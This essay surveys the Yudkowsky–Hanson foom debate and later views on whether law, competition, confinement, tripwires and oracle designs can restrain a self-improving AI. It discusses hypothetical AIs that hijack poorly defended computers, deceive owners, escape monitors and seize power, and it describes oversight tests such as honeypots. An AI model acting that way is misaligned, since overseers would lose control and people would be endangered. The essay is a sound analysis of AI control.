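But an AI doesn't start at a random point on the scale. One commenter on the blog objected that people would do all the work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and that it would keep relying on the human economy for parts. Its early growth would therefore run at a human pace. The evidence from evolution is also flawed, because only a species whose ancestors happened to have an easy path to intelligence is around to examine it. Yudkowsky later called his short version of the hominid argument "incredibly oversimplified". The compound-interest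 equation has no keyhole, since *m* can take any value, so a *k* above 1 is consistent with doubling every minute or every decade. The argument gives good reason to think growth could change abruptly once the loop closes, but much less reason to think the change would take weeks.

Yudkowsky also described how extra hardware could cause a sudden jump. He imagined an AI improving so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each further improvement would have more effect because it would run on all the new machines. That might push the AI past the critical point.

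This supports restraints, though he didn't use it that way. An AI with no access to other people's computers, or to money for renting them, would still have most of its fifty years to go. It would also be fairly weak by his standards, since he thought breaking into those machines might not take what people would regard as genius. Ordinary computer security could help a great deal at that stage.

### Hanson's case: many small innovations

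Hanson approached the same loop as an investor would. He imagined a company called UberTool, which planned to develop tools that help improve one another and keep the best ones to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart, an American engineer, saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He understood the century's most powerful invention earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, and his skilled team used its own tools to improve its tools. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

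Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and these insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. If AI is like that, a project that isolates itself from the community to keep its secrets will miss most of the progress.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a computer gives its designers a 10 percent advantage, people still do most of the work, and a mouse cannot design a better mouse. Yudkowsky said that if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, the consequences for the world might have been serious. Hanson thought 10 percent was far too low for modern office tools. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that only the gains that go back into making better tools count, but neither of them had measured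 those gains.

Hanson's second argument came from economic history. By his count, the growth rate of the human world has made a large and lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He expected a fourth jump, probably from AI or from computer emulations of human brains ("ems"), after which the world economy would double every one to twelve months. It now takes about fifteen years to double, so he was forecasting growth 15 to 180 times as fast as today's, which is far from gradual.

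He also tested Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. If growth depends mainly on changes to the optimizing process itself, the arrival of human culture should have caused a much bigger jump than farming or industry did, yet the three look similar in size. Writing can't have caused farming either, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little help to farmers. Yudkowsky replied that the past contained no AI rewriting its own code, so extending its trends into a future with one was a mistake. Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that there are unlimited possible analogies and everyone has a different one. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own analogy with uranium piles.

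The part of Hanson's case most relevant to restraints concerns the gap between the best competitor and the rest. He asked readers to imagine several firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed what makes their results more or less unequal. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if one win helps a firm to win again, or if the first to seize a resource can keep it easily. It shrinks if information leaks, if firms share standards, if they own parts of one another, or if they need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking much more easily, which he thought was a good sign.

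Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added factors of his own. The one he cared about most was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and didn't see why AIs should build up an advantage faster than human teams with tools.

### The danger of forecasting one winner

In a post called "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that expecting a single winner is itself dangerous. People who believe the other side wants total victory may decide they must never cooperate with it and must put everything they have into the fight. Any technology can turn into such a contest if enough people expect others to treat it as one. Anyone who says AI is more winner-take-all than other technologies therefore needs an argument other than this effect, and Hanson said he was still waiting to hear one.

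Yudkowsky replied that expectations can create a winner only in certain conditions. If technology advances smoothly, nobody dominates, even when everyone hoards their discoveries. On a steeper path, the leader pulls away only if people hoard, so fear of a winner can produce one by leading people to hoard. The path may also contain cliffs, where whoever makes the next discovery could take over the world, however much everyone has shared before then. He thought that nanotechnology was probably on the steeper path and that AI had a cliff.

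He also insisted that technology determines whether the winner has this option, not how the winner would use it. He borrowed Bostrom's word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. An AI that wanted only paperclips would seize everything, including the atoms in people's bodies, while a Friendly AI need not kill or command anybody. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton more frightening, because many powerful agents would waste much of the universe on attack and defence, and nobody could stop a sadist who owned a population of captive minds.

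Hanson thought that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of war, even if the AI was meant to be kind. If AIs can't take over easily, announcing such a plan could start a serious and needless conflict. But he said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared its assumptions.

Both men had a point about restraints. Rivals can check one another only while they trade, leak and copy, and a race for total victory would end much of that. Yudkowsky mentioned some ways to avoid a cliff, such as binding agreements that the parties enforce by inspecting source code or by continuous monitoring. These are external restraints that people would have to set up before anyone reached the cliff, and they would need the kind of cooperation that Hanson feared the forecast would destroy.

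### Who could still apply a check

As Hanson understood the foom story, an AI goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. The world hardly notices it while it is stupid, and nobody can contain it once it is smart. Regulators, courts, customers and rival developers would therefore have less than a week between first noticing the AI and losing any power to restrain it.

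In the future Hanson expected, all of these restraints keep working. A customer can go to another supplier. A rival can copy a good idea, or build a defence against a bad one with AI of similar strength. A court can punish one firm because the firm is small beside the rest of the economy. Hanson later came to rely on law more than on giving AIs the right values. He doubted that a single project would escape all these restraints. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of that scenario, in which one AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and find a big innovation in software architecture.

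Yudkowsky noticed at the time that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his forecast, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on locality. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the capability of the rest of the world, putting it about ten doublings behind.

| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Project draws level after |
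|---|---|---|
| month | 15 years | 10 months |
| year | 15 years | 10.7 years |
| month | month | never |

A project that doubles only once a year will overtake a world that keeps growing at its present pace, but even doubling every month won't let it do so if its discoveries leak quickly enough for everyone else to keep up.

Speed still matters, even to Hanson. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 24 times during the two years it took to pass a law, growing nearly 17 million times as large. Competing AI firms might still hold one another in check at that pace, but a human legislature would be of little use, and the firms' checks on one another might not protect people. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later argument of Hanson's that does depend on time. He expected the next transition to last roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for the ordinary testing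 of large computer systems to reveal problems with an AI's goals.

The clearest exchange came in December 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not require a foom of one week and would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Other commenters cited Apple and hedge funds, which keep their secrets fairly well. One asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the AI's goals were changed.

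An inspector or a whistleblower could stop an AI that needed two years of secrecy, but not one that needed only a week. Yudkowsky's claim still supports getting the AI's goals right, since a two-year foom that nobody notices ends the same way as a week-long one. But it does not show that restraints are useless, because the outcome of a two-year foom depends on whether anyone outside finds out in time. James Miller suggested that both men might be right, if Hanson was describing the years after the first ems and Yudkowsky the days around a later explosion.

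### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to restate the debate as a question that evidence could answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, whether by acquiring more computers, making them faster or improving its algorithms. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possible answers, using *k*, the neutron multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, as a metaphor.

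If *k* is below 1, the result is a fizzle. Suppose *w* units of thinking improve performance only by log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the first return is 3. Reinvesting it gives log(1,003), or about 3.0013, and each further round adds less than a millionth. Millions of copies of a great mathematician would then accomplish little more than one copy, and life would go on mostly as before.

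Yudkowsky called the case where *k* is just above 1 "combustion", and he took it to be roughly Hanson's view. In this view, world growth has been about exponential for many decades, and any single AI would be small compared with an economy of seven billion people. AI would raise growth gradually, so people would have some chance to react, even though the upheaval would be unprecedented.

An explosion needs a *k* well above 1 on short timescales. In this scenario, the AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them by email from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build nanotechnology.

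Yudkowsky thought that hominid evolution, the progress of computer chips and the record of chess programs were all evidence about which answer was right, but people interpreted the same history differently. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which other curves the historical record rules out. Someone who believes in logarithmic returns has to explain why brains did not take longer and longer to improve, while someone who believes in an explosion has to explain why human growth has been so steady. Yudkowsky's explanation for the steady growth was that people have never been able to reinvest their profits in bigger or faster brains. He didn't expect every question to have an answer, and thought that the date of an intelligence explosion, for example, probably could not be predicted.

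This was a real advance on trading analogies, but the return on reinvestment leaves out two things that overseers need to know. The first is how long each round of reinvestment takes. Chip factories play the same role in Yudkowsky's explosion as delayed neutrons do in the pile, because growth that has to wait for them is slow enough for people to follow. A rule that made each new version of an AI wait for human approval would also slow growth, provided that developers obeyed it and the AI had no quicker route. The second thing overseers need to know is who gets the returns. Yudkowsky asked whether a single AI "or a global population of AIs" could go critical, and only if a single AI did so would nobody be left to check it.

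### What deep learning did to the 2008 picture

Yudkowsky thought the first strong evidence for deciding between the two positions came from the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, without studying human games. It used a single neural network, a simpler design than that of earlier versions. After three days on four of Google's specialised chips, it was better than any human.

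Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson on two points. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, yet the program played better without centuries of human Go theory. He had also expected progress to need components from many firms, but one laboratory built the program more or less by itself. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, and no AI redesigned itself along the way. Yudkowsky said that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", so he would have lost money betting against such speed.

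Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is weak evidence of what a strong and broad intelligence needs, and that the human brain, the best example available, looks complex. Yudkowsky had already conceded that Go is a closed world and that AlphaGo Zero was no general AI. The outcome is clearer in their disagreement over Cyc, the project Lenat started after Eurisko to build an AI by entering everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson admired it and Yudkowsky thought it worthless. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, finds Yudkowsky "obviously right" because today's language models don't need anything in Cyc, and adds that Hanson had partly conceded by 2011.

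In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had presented to Hanson suggested. But it had also done so in a different way. In 2008 he believed that intelligence was mostly architecture and that architecture was mostly deep insight, which a few people in a basement might have. AlphaGo Zero had a simple architecture, and he thought others could not easily copy it because Google had chips that were not generally available, because DeepMind was unusually skilled at using known ideas, or both.

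This partly helps outside checks. Governments can count chips and refuse to sell them, which they can't do with an insight. But people who plan to tighten their restraints once an AI begins to redesign itself would have had no warning from AlphaGo Zero, because three days of ordinary training took it past every human player without any self-redesign.

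## Hanson's alternative, 2009 to 2017: law and competition as restraints

In October 2009, about two dozen experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. That autumn Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. He thought law was more important than robots' values, and he answered both groups in a blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*.

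Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to know whether the new country had a use for their skills, good products at low prices, and little crime, and few would look up how its people had answered the World Values Survey. A country choosing immigrants should likewise look for capable people who obey the law. The immigrants' other values matter less, though a keen hiker might prefer immigrants who don't use the trails.

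He applied this differently to two periods. The first lasts as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people. In this period, people are like the country choosing immigrants, and should want robots to be as capable as possible because capable robots make better trading partners. Both sides must also accept the same law as a good enough way to settle disputes, so that neither turns to theft or revolt.

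In the second period, robots are vastly more capable, and people have few skills left to sell. Like pensioners choosing where to retire, people don't need to be useful to the locals, but they do need the locals to respect their savings. Hanson thought this could last a long time if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. A small share of a vastly richer economy would let people live comfortably, though they would no longer be central to it.

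Most restraints stop working once an AI becomes more capable than the people who apply them. Law, the restraint Hanson proposes, might keep working even against superintelligence, because in the second period AIs would enforce it on one another and protect people's savings as a side effect. But this requires many AIs that can check one another, and it fails if they find a way to keep the law's protections for themselves while denying them to people.

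One reader objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. But law also works on people who don't value obeying it. A shopkeeper who is willing to cheat on his taxes may still pay them for fear of the fine. This deterrence works only if he has something to lose and the enforcer is strong enough to take it. Rules are also easier to check than values. An inspector can find out whether a factory dumped solvent into a river, but would struggle to tell whether its managers care about pollution.

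### Organisations and the foom condition

By 2017 far more people were working on AI risk, and Hanson thought foom was still the best argument for their work. He restated his side of the old debate in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* while revising *The Age of Em*, his book about brain emulations.

Hanson mainly compared AI with organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which are much more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter too. Yet they stay largely under control, and none has destroyed the world. Outsiders restrain an organisation by suing or prosecuting it, along with its owners and managers, when it harms them, and by taking their business elsewhere. People it hasn't hurt may shun it for breaking social norms, and political coalitions may exclude it and turn government policy against it. Outsiders don't usually rely on approving each action in advance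 or studying the organisation's motives, two of the methods people were proposing for AI.

Owners do most of the everyday work of controlling what they own, because they lose their investment if they fail and may also face claims for damages. Hanson therefore thought that anyone building an AI should consider how to control it, but that the rest of society could mostly leave this to the builder, just as it leaves supermarkets to manage their own stockrooms.

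Hanson admitted that these methods sometimes fail to prevent war, revolution, theft and lies. They have also never let one generation keep control of the next, though they do let the old save for a comfortable retirement. He thought that keeping such control was a very hard problem and not obviously one worth solving. His restraints will be too weak, however slowly AI arrives, for anyone who wants people to stay in charge permanently and not just be safe and well off.

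This assumes that no single organisation outgrows the rest. Hanson accepted that if one small team's AI could become more powerful than everyone else combined within hours or months, law, competition, norms and politics might not restrain it. Safety would then depend more on the system's initial design, as Yudkowsky had said. Hanson concluded that if foom is unlikely, society gains much less from working on AI risk now, and most of that work can wait until there are real systems to study.

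### Why he would wait

Hanson took a slow takeoff as a reason to wait before working on restraints, while others who expect one often take it as a reason to start early, since the restraints would stay useful for years. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he wrote that he was "honestly puzzled" by the many experts who rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios and still thought the subject urgent. He was at least as confident in restraints as they were, but he trusted existing ones and expected people to design better ones for AI once they could see how it failed.

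Hanson gave the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army might stop answering to its owners or its government, and could do a lot of damage before they cut off its supplies. Hanson compared this to a coup, which firms and armies already guard against. He didn't see why a coup by an AI should worry outsiders more than one by people. He relied on liability insurance for cars, planes and power stations, whose failure can hurt bystanders.

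The taxi firm is a good example, but the army is a poor one, because a country has good reason to worry when its neighbour loses control of an army, and no insurer could pay for a lost war.

In 2019 Hanson gave a fuller case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more later and that money saved today will buy more work then. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it would be absurd to train a field of experts so far ahead, because a field is only worth building shortly before people need it.

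How soon people need it depends partly on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come in any year, the chance is half a percent a year, or about 2.5 percent over the next five years. Hanson agreed that this would justify some work now. If it depends instead on a hundred advances in sequence, each taking two years on average, the quick ones and the slow ones largely cancel out. Human-level AI will then probably arrive within 20 years of the average date, and has practically no chance of arriving in the next five years. Hanson thought AI was more like this second case, as most innovation has been, and that human-level AI was at least a century away.

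Much of the argument depended on that forecast, and progress since 2019 has made a century look far too long. Small steps serve as a warning only to someone who knows roughly how many are left, and they can also come faster than before.

Hanson did propose one restraint designed for AI. His *Foom Liability* (2023) would make owners pay extra damages when an AI does harm in a way that resembles the start of a foom:

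*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm. Lawmakers would choose *M*, an amount above zero, and *F*, a number above 1. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently. If *M* were $1 million and *F* were 2, values invented for this example, an accident that did $100,000 of harm would cost $1.1 million if none of the conditions applied, $17.6 million with four, and about $282 million with all eight.

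No court could collect damages after a real foom, so the rule would have to work beforehand, by making small accidents so expensive that owners avoided the conditions behind them. Yudkowsky said that if the rule were enforced worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." The rule would also put little burden on owners if Hanson was right that foom is unlikely, because few accidents would meet many of the conditions.

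### Would the law still protect people?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on these questions, replied to the 2017 post in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). Dai expected property rights to fail once AIs were far more capable than people, even if many AIs advanced together and none foomed. Even if the rights held, AIs might use propaganda, cults or clever philosophy to change what people believed and wanted, and so persuade them to give their property away.

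Hanson responded to the worry about property by proposing that AIs and people stay under the same institutions. In his 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said that separate legal, financial and political systems for AIs would be one of the biggest risks, because powerful AIs could then disrupt the human systems with little harm to themselves. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that people have to watch for sudden changes in the law, and said that someone choosing a place to retire needs a longer forecast than someone visiting for a week. But Shapira had meant Poland to stand for the whole world, so people would have nowhere else to retire.

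Later defenders of Hanson's argument include Guive Assadi, who argues in *The case for AI property rights* that superhuman AIs would leave people's property alone because each AI would fear having its own seized next. Similarly, the rest of the United States could change the law and seize Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars excluding federal property, but doing so would make every other state's property less secure.

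This deters AIs if they can't tell where the seizures would stop, but they might be able to tell easily, since the line between AIs and people is clear. For example, when the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, neither government asked the Alaska Natives who lived there, yet Americans stayed confident in their own property titles.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have basic private-law rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. But they don't expect existing law to prevent conflict. Using game theory, they argue that under today's rules people and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict badly harms both. On this view, legislators have to change the law before AIs become powerful enough to fight, so they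 have less room to wait.

### What waiting could cost

Dai's other main objection was that some work can't be hurried. The safest ways of giving AIs good values might require answers to hard philosophical questions. Finding those answers could take a century even if people started at once, in which case a clear warning ten years ahead would be useless. Hanson replied in the comments that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted", and said he doubted philosophy would help much.

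Several other commenters disagreed with him about time. One said that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project grows as time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a job that takes ten programmers 20 years would take ten billion programmers two years. The same commenter pointed out that separate teams looking for a single breakthrough do better, because each new team adds another chance of finding it.

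So the harm of waiting depends on the kind of work. A firm can fairly quickly hire more people to watch an AI's outputs, and they will do it better once they have a real system to watch, but a theory of good values might take a few people decades to work out. Hanson's advice therefore suits restraints better than Friendly AI, though even a restraint can need a law or a treaty, which takes a long time to put in place.

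Someone who accepts all of Hanson's reasoning may still have to act early. Another commenter noted that if foom has a 50 percent chance, and a world without foom will have plenty of warning and money later, today's money should go to preparing for foom.

### Organisations without people

Shapira had already challenged the comparison with organisations in 2023, in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. A large firm may be somewhat smarter than its customers, but Shapira expected AIs to be so much smarter than any firm that experience with firms would be little help in controlling them. Hanson replied that this assumed the conclusion, because an AI could only be that far ahead of all others after it had fooled or outrun its owners. Its superintelligence therefore couldn't explain why they had failed to notice its early growth.

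Hanson was right about the order of events, but owners can miss the early growth of an AI that isn't superintelligent. A commenter pointed out that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would stop a training run when one appeared. The reply was that businesses watch their revenue closely and would notice unhappy customers. But an AI planning to seize power has no reason to make customers unhappy beforehand.

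Unlike an AI, an organisation also needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, resign, go on strike or talk to a journalist. A general planning a coup has to persuade many soldiers. Governments and firms have also had to keep people fairly content because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AIs took over those roles, some of the checks that Hanson relied on would weaken, and this could happen gradually, without a foom.

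### Hanson in 2024 and after

In the 2024 debate Hanson still thought that AI might take a century to do most jobs. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent because he thought it would require many separate things to go wrong. He listed seven, including a weak system improving enormously, its owners failing to stop it, its values changing, and no other AI opposing it. If the seven were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent.

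Shapira replied that the seven are not independent, since a system that has grown enormously and has the wrong goals has probably already escaped its monitors. This greatly affects their combined probability. If two of the seven had even chances and each of the other five then had a 90 percent chance, the probability of all seven would be about 15 percent.

Hanson said he would watch for a marked rise in the rate at which machines take over jobs. He expected any acceleration in growth to take perhaps five years, long enough for people to notice and look more closely. Shapira pointed out that the ecosystem no longer keeps humans in check, and suggested that the economy might likewise fail to restrain AI. Hanson answered that other species a million years ago had no councils to watch for threats and coordinate a response. In his written analysis after the debate, Shapira compared people to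 tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. The tigers might have had decades of warning, but a species adapts over hundreds of thousands of years. The comparison is unfair to people, who can respond much faster, but job losses are still a late signal because an AI could become dangerous inside a laboratory before it replaced many workers elsewhere.

Hanson's main concern has since shifted to cultural drift. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that humanity has damaged the process that used to weed out harmful customs. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Now it has one or two hundred national cultures and a global elite that behaves much the same everywhere, so a harmful trend such as falling fertility can spread with little to stop it.

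*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* presents AI as a possible remedy. Hanson hopes that people will let capitalism shape the cultures of AIs more freely than they let it shape their own, but he worries that they will instead protect AIs from the market or pass laws that force AIs to follow human culture. He therefore now opposes that kind of legal restraint on AI, because it would interfere with competition. A commenter asked why anyone would want AI cultures to adapt better, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Hanson's 2009 answer to this concern was that people could live on their savings under a law that AIs also needed. That would work only if competition continued to favour AIs that kept the law.

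## Middle positions, 2011 to 2014: Karnofsky, Tallinn, Sotala and Bostrom

Yudkowsky expected restraints to be useful only briefly, while Hanson expected law and competition to keep working as long as no project pulled far ahead. Between 2011 and 2014, several people took intermediate positions. They disagreed about how a takeoff would go, but all saw some use for restraints, and most expected restraints to eventually stop being useful.

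### Karnofsky and Tallinn on an AI that only answers questions

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, did useful work. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, thought it did. They talked by phone on 10 May with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and then exchanged emails for six weeks. Karnofsky and Tallinn published the whole discussion (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

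Karnofsky argued that the institute's work would matter only in one kind of hard takeoff, in which a machine became superintelligent more or less overnight by rewriting its own source code. He thought it more likely that people working with computers would stay ahead of computers working alone, even at understanding intelligence. Such teams would have far better tools than the institute had in 2011 and could quickly redo everything it had done. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

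Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, so he thought building safety tools too early was much better than doing nothing. His example was an external restraint, "tripwires" that an AI would not notice and that would automatically shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. Like the improvement counter in *Creating Friendly AI*, a tripwire could work in a takeoff too fast for any person to follow.

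Tallinn accepted that a hard takeoff could take forms the institute wasn't studying, such as scientists who had uploaded their minds to computers building an AI very quickly. But he thought every form was dangerous, because hard takeoffs are "one-way transitions that we can't course-correct nor reverse". Karnofsky recalled that on the phone Tallinn had defined a hard takeoff as one that gives people no time to react, and Tallinn offered to put this back into the notes. That definition makes it trivially true that nobody could respond during a hard takeoff. It doesn't follow that every very quick advance in AI would be dangerous, or that restraints already in place would fail.

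Karnofsky made the first of these points with the example of arithmetic. Once people worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers became vastly better at it than people practically overnight, without having to rewrite themselves. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could write a program that was suddenly far better at it than they were. The program would only report the likely results of different actions. An AI of this kind, which only answers questions, is called an oracle. Karnofsky concluded that a fast takeoff need not be unsafe.

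He was right that speed and danger are different, but arithmetic is an easy case because a calculator is superhuman at only one narrow task and no one can use it to plan how to seize power.

Tallinn replied that there were three possibilities. If the oracle can't predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware, it isn't really more powerful than its makers, and he would not call its arrival a takeoff. If it can predict those effects better than its developers and makes the changes, the result is the usual scenario of runaway self-improvement. The third possibility is an oracle that could improve itself but doesn't.

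At first Tallinn assumed that this restrained oracle would need protective mechanisms to limit its resources or its ability to examine itself, and he thought these were worth researching. Karnofsky saw no need for them. He pictured a program of two lines, one to calculate a prediction and one to print it. Tallinn then allowed that the oracle might lack any drive to improve itself, but he still thought the arrangement unstable, because anyone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then sent that data. His example of a goal was removing as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere.

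An oracle is harmless only while a person decides whether to act on its answers. Its owners could remove that person on the first day of even a very slow takeoff, so how long this restraint stays useful depends on them at least as much as on takeoff speed.

Karnofsky didn't expect people to connect an oracle to something that acts unless they were very confident that it was safe. Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the driver, and he thought that connecting it to the steering would be neither easy nor tempting. He worried more about a greedy owner, who might have a week's lead over everyone else and could use the oracle to design superweapons. He thought a fast takeoff would be safe if the owner meant well and let other people impose checks. But nobody could set up those checks within a week, so people would have to prepare them in advance.

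Tallinn thought competition would gradually weaken the arrangement. If several groups had oracles, each group would want its oracle to spend less time waiting for a person and to improve its own code. Later events have supported this view. Language models at first only produced text, but developers soon connected them to web browsers and to tools for writing and running programs.

By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky had found a specific disagreement. Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would be an oracle, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 percent because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1 percent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He thought more specialised AI would most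 likely make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed. He also pointed out that splitting any prediction into enough parts makes it look improbable, and that the institute's own scenario had many parts.

### Confinement for the medium term

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is the fullest review of restraints from this period. Kaj Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed about 300 works on what to do about dangerous AI. They reported that the writers they surveyed seemed to agree that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AIs but were "useless against truly superintelligent ones".

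The survey describes several ways of gaining that time. Overseers can limit a confined AI to "safe questions", which a person could eventually answer without it. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to try first, and the AI's advice would only save time. Overseers can also test the AI's honesty by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. They can leave a tempting resource somewhere the AI is forbidden to go and see whether the AI takes it, or give the same problem to several different AIs and compare the results.

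People can also use AIs as guards. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. This would let overseers grow stronger along with the system they oversee. But the whole chain would fail if any link failed, and people would still need an AI they could trust at the bottom.

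Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended confinement, oracles and some kinds of built-in weakness for the medium term, such as giving an AI goals so easy to satisfy that it had little to gain from seizing power. They particularly liked ready-made confinement software that was cheap and easy to use, because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have spent nothing on security, while its AI might still be weak enough for ordinary confinement to hold. However, they worried that such software could make a team believe it had done its duty.

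They did not consider any of this a solution, partly because a team that confines its own AI does not restrain the AI of a less careful team. Owners also have strong reasons to give a confined AI more freedom. By the time of the survey, trading programs already made decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. The American military planned to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where they order each attack, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can step in. Even an oracle that was never released might end up making the decisions in practice if people routinely followed its advice. The survey cites a warning that doctors could come to follow the recommendations of APACHE, a medical advice program, automatically as their trust in it grew.

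These pressures need time to work, so a slow takeoff, which the survey calls a "soft takeoff", gives them more opportunity as well as giving overseers longer to prepare. It could also leave many AIs spread through the economy, which would make a later, faster takeoff harder to contain. Still, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AIs are easier to control when people have more time to react. They defined a hard takeoff as one in which an AI takes control of the world "within a few years or less". Earlier writers had set the limit at months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought society might not react properly even in a few years.

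They also doubted that a takeoff had to be either soft or hard. Sotala expected a hard takeoff eventually, but thought a longer and softer one might come first. In the survey's example, AI advances gently for ten years and people come to feel safe, until a hardware breakthrough sets off a hard takeoff.

The same thing could happen without a breakthrough, as AI gradually takes over the work of developing AI. Suppose a project needs 100 months of human work, and whatever AI takes over takes no time. When AI does half the work, the project takes 50 months, which is only twice as fast. Going from 50 percent to 99 percent cuts the time to one month, which is another 50 times as fast (the survey's figure is 99, but the rule it refers to gives 50). Overseers who judged the danger by the first half of the process would badly underestimate the second, and restraints that had worked for ten years might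 stay useful for only months more.

### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom tried to work out how explosive the change would be. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, set out the equation behind his forecast in a form that allows calculation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* ÷ *R*

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance. At crossover the AI supplies as much of *O* as its developers and the rest of the world combined.

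In one of his examples, recalcitrance stays at a constant level *k*, and the AI does all the work, applying its whole intelligence to improving itself. *O* is then equal to *I*, and

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, so *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*)

where *A* is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69*k*. If *k* is 26 months, the AI doubles in capability every 18 months. Bostrom thought the doubling time could be mere seconds in some scenarios.

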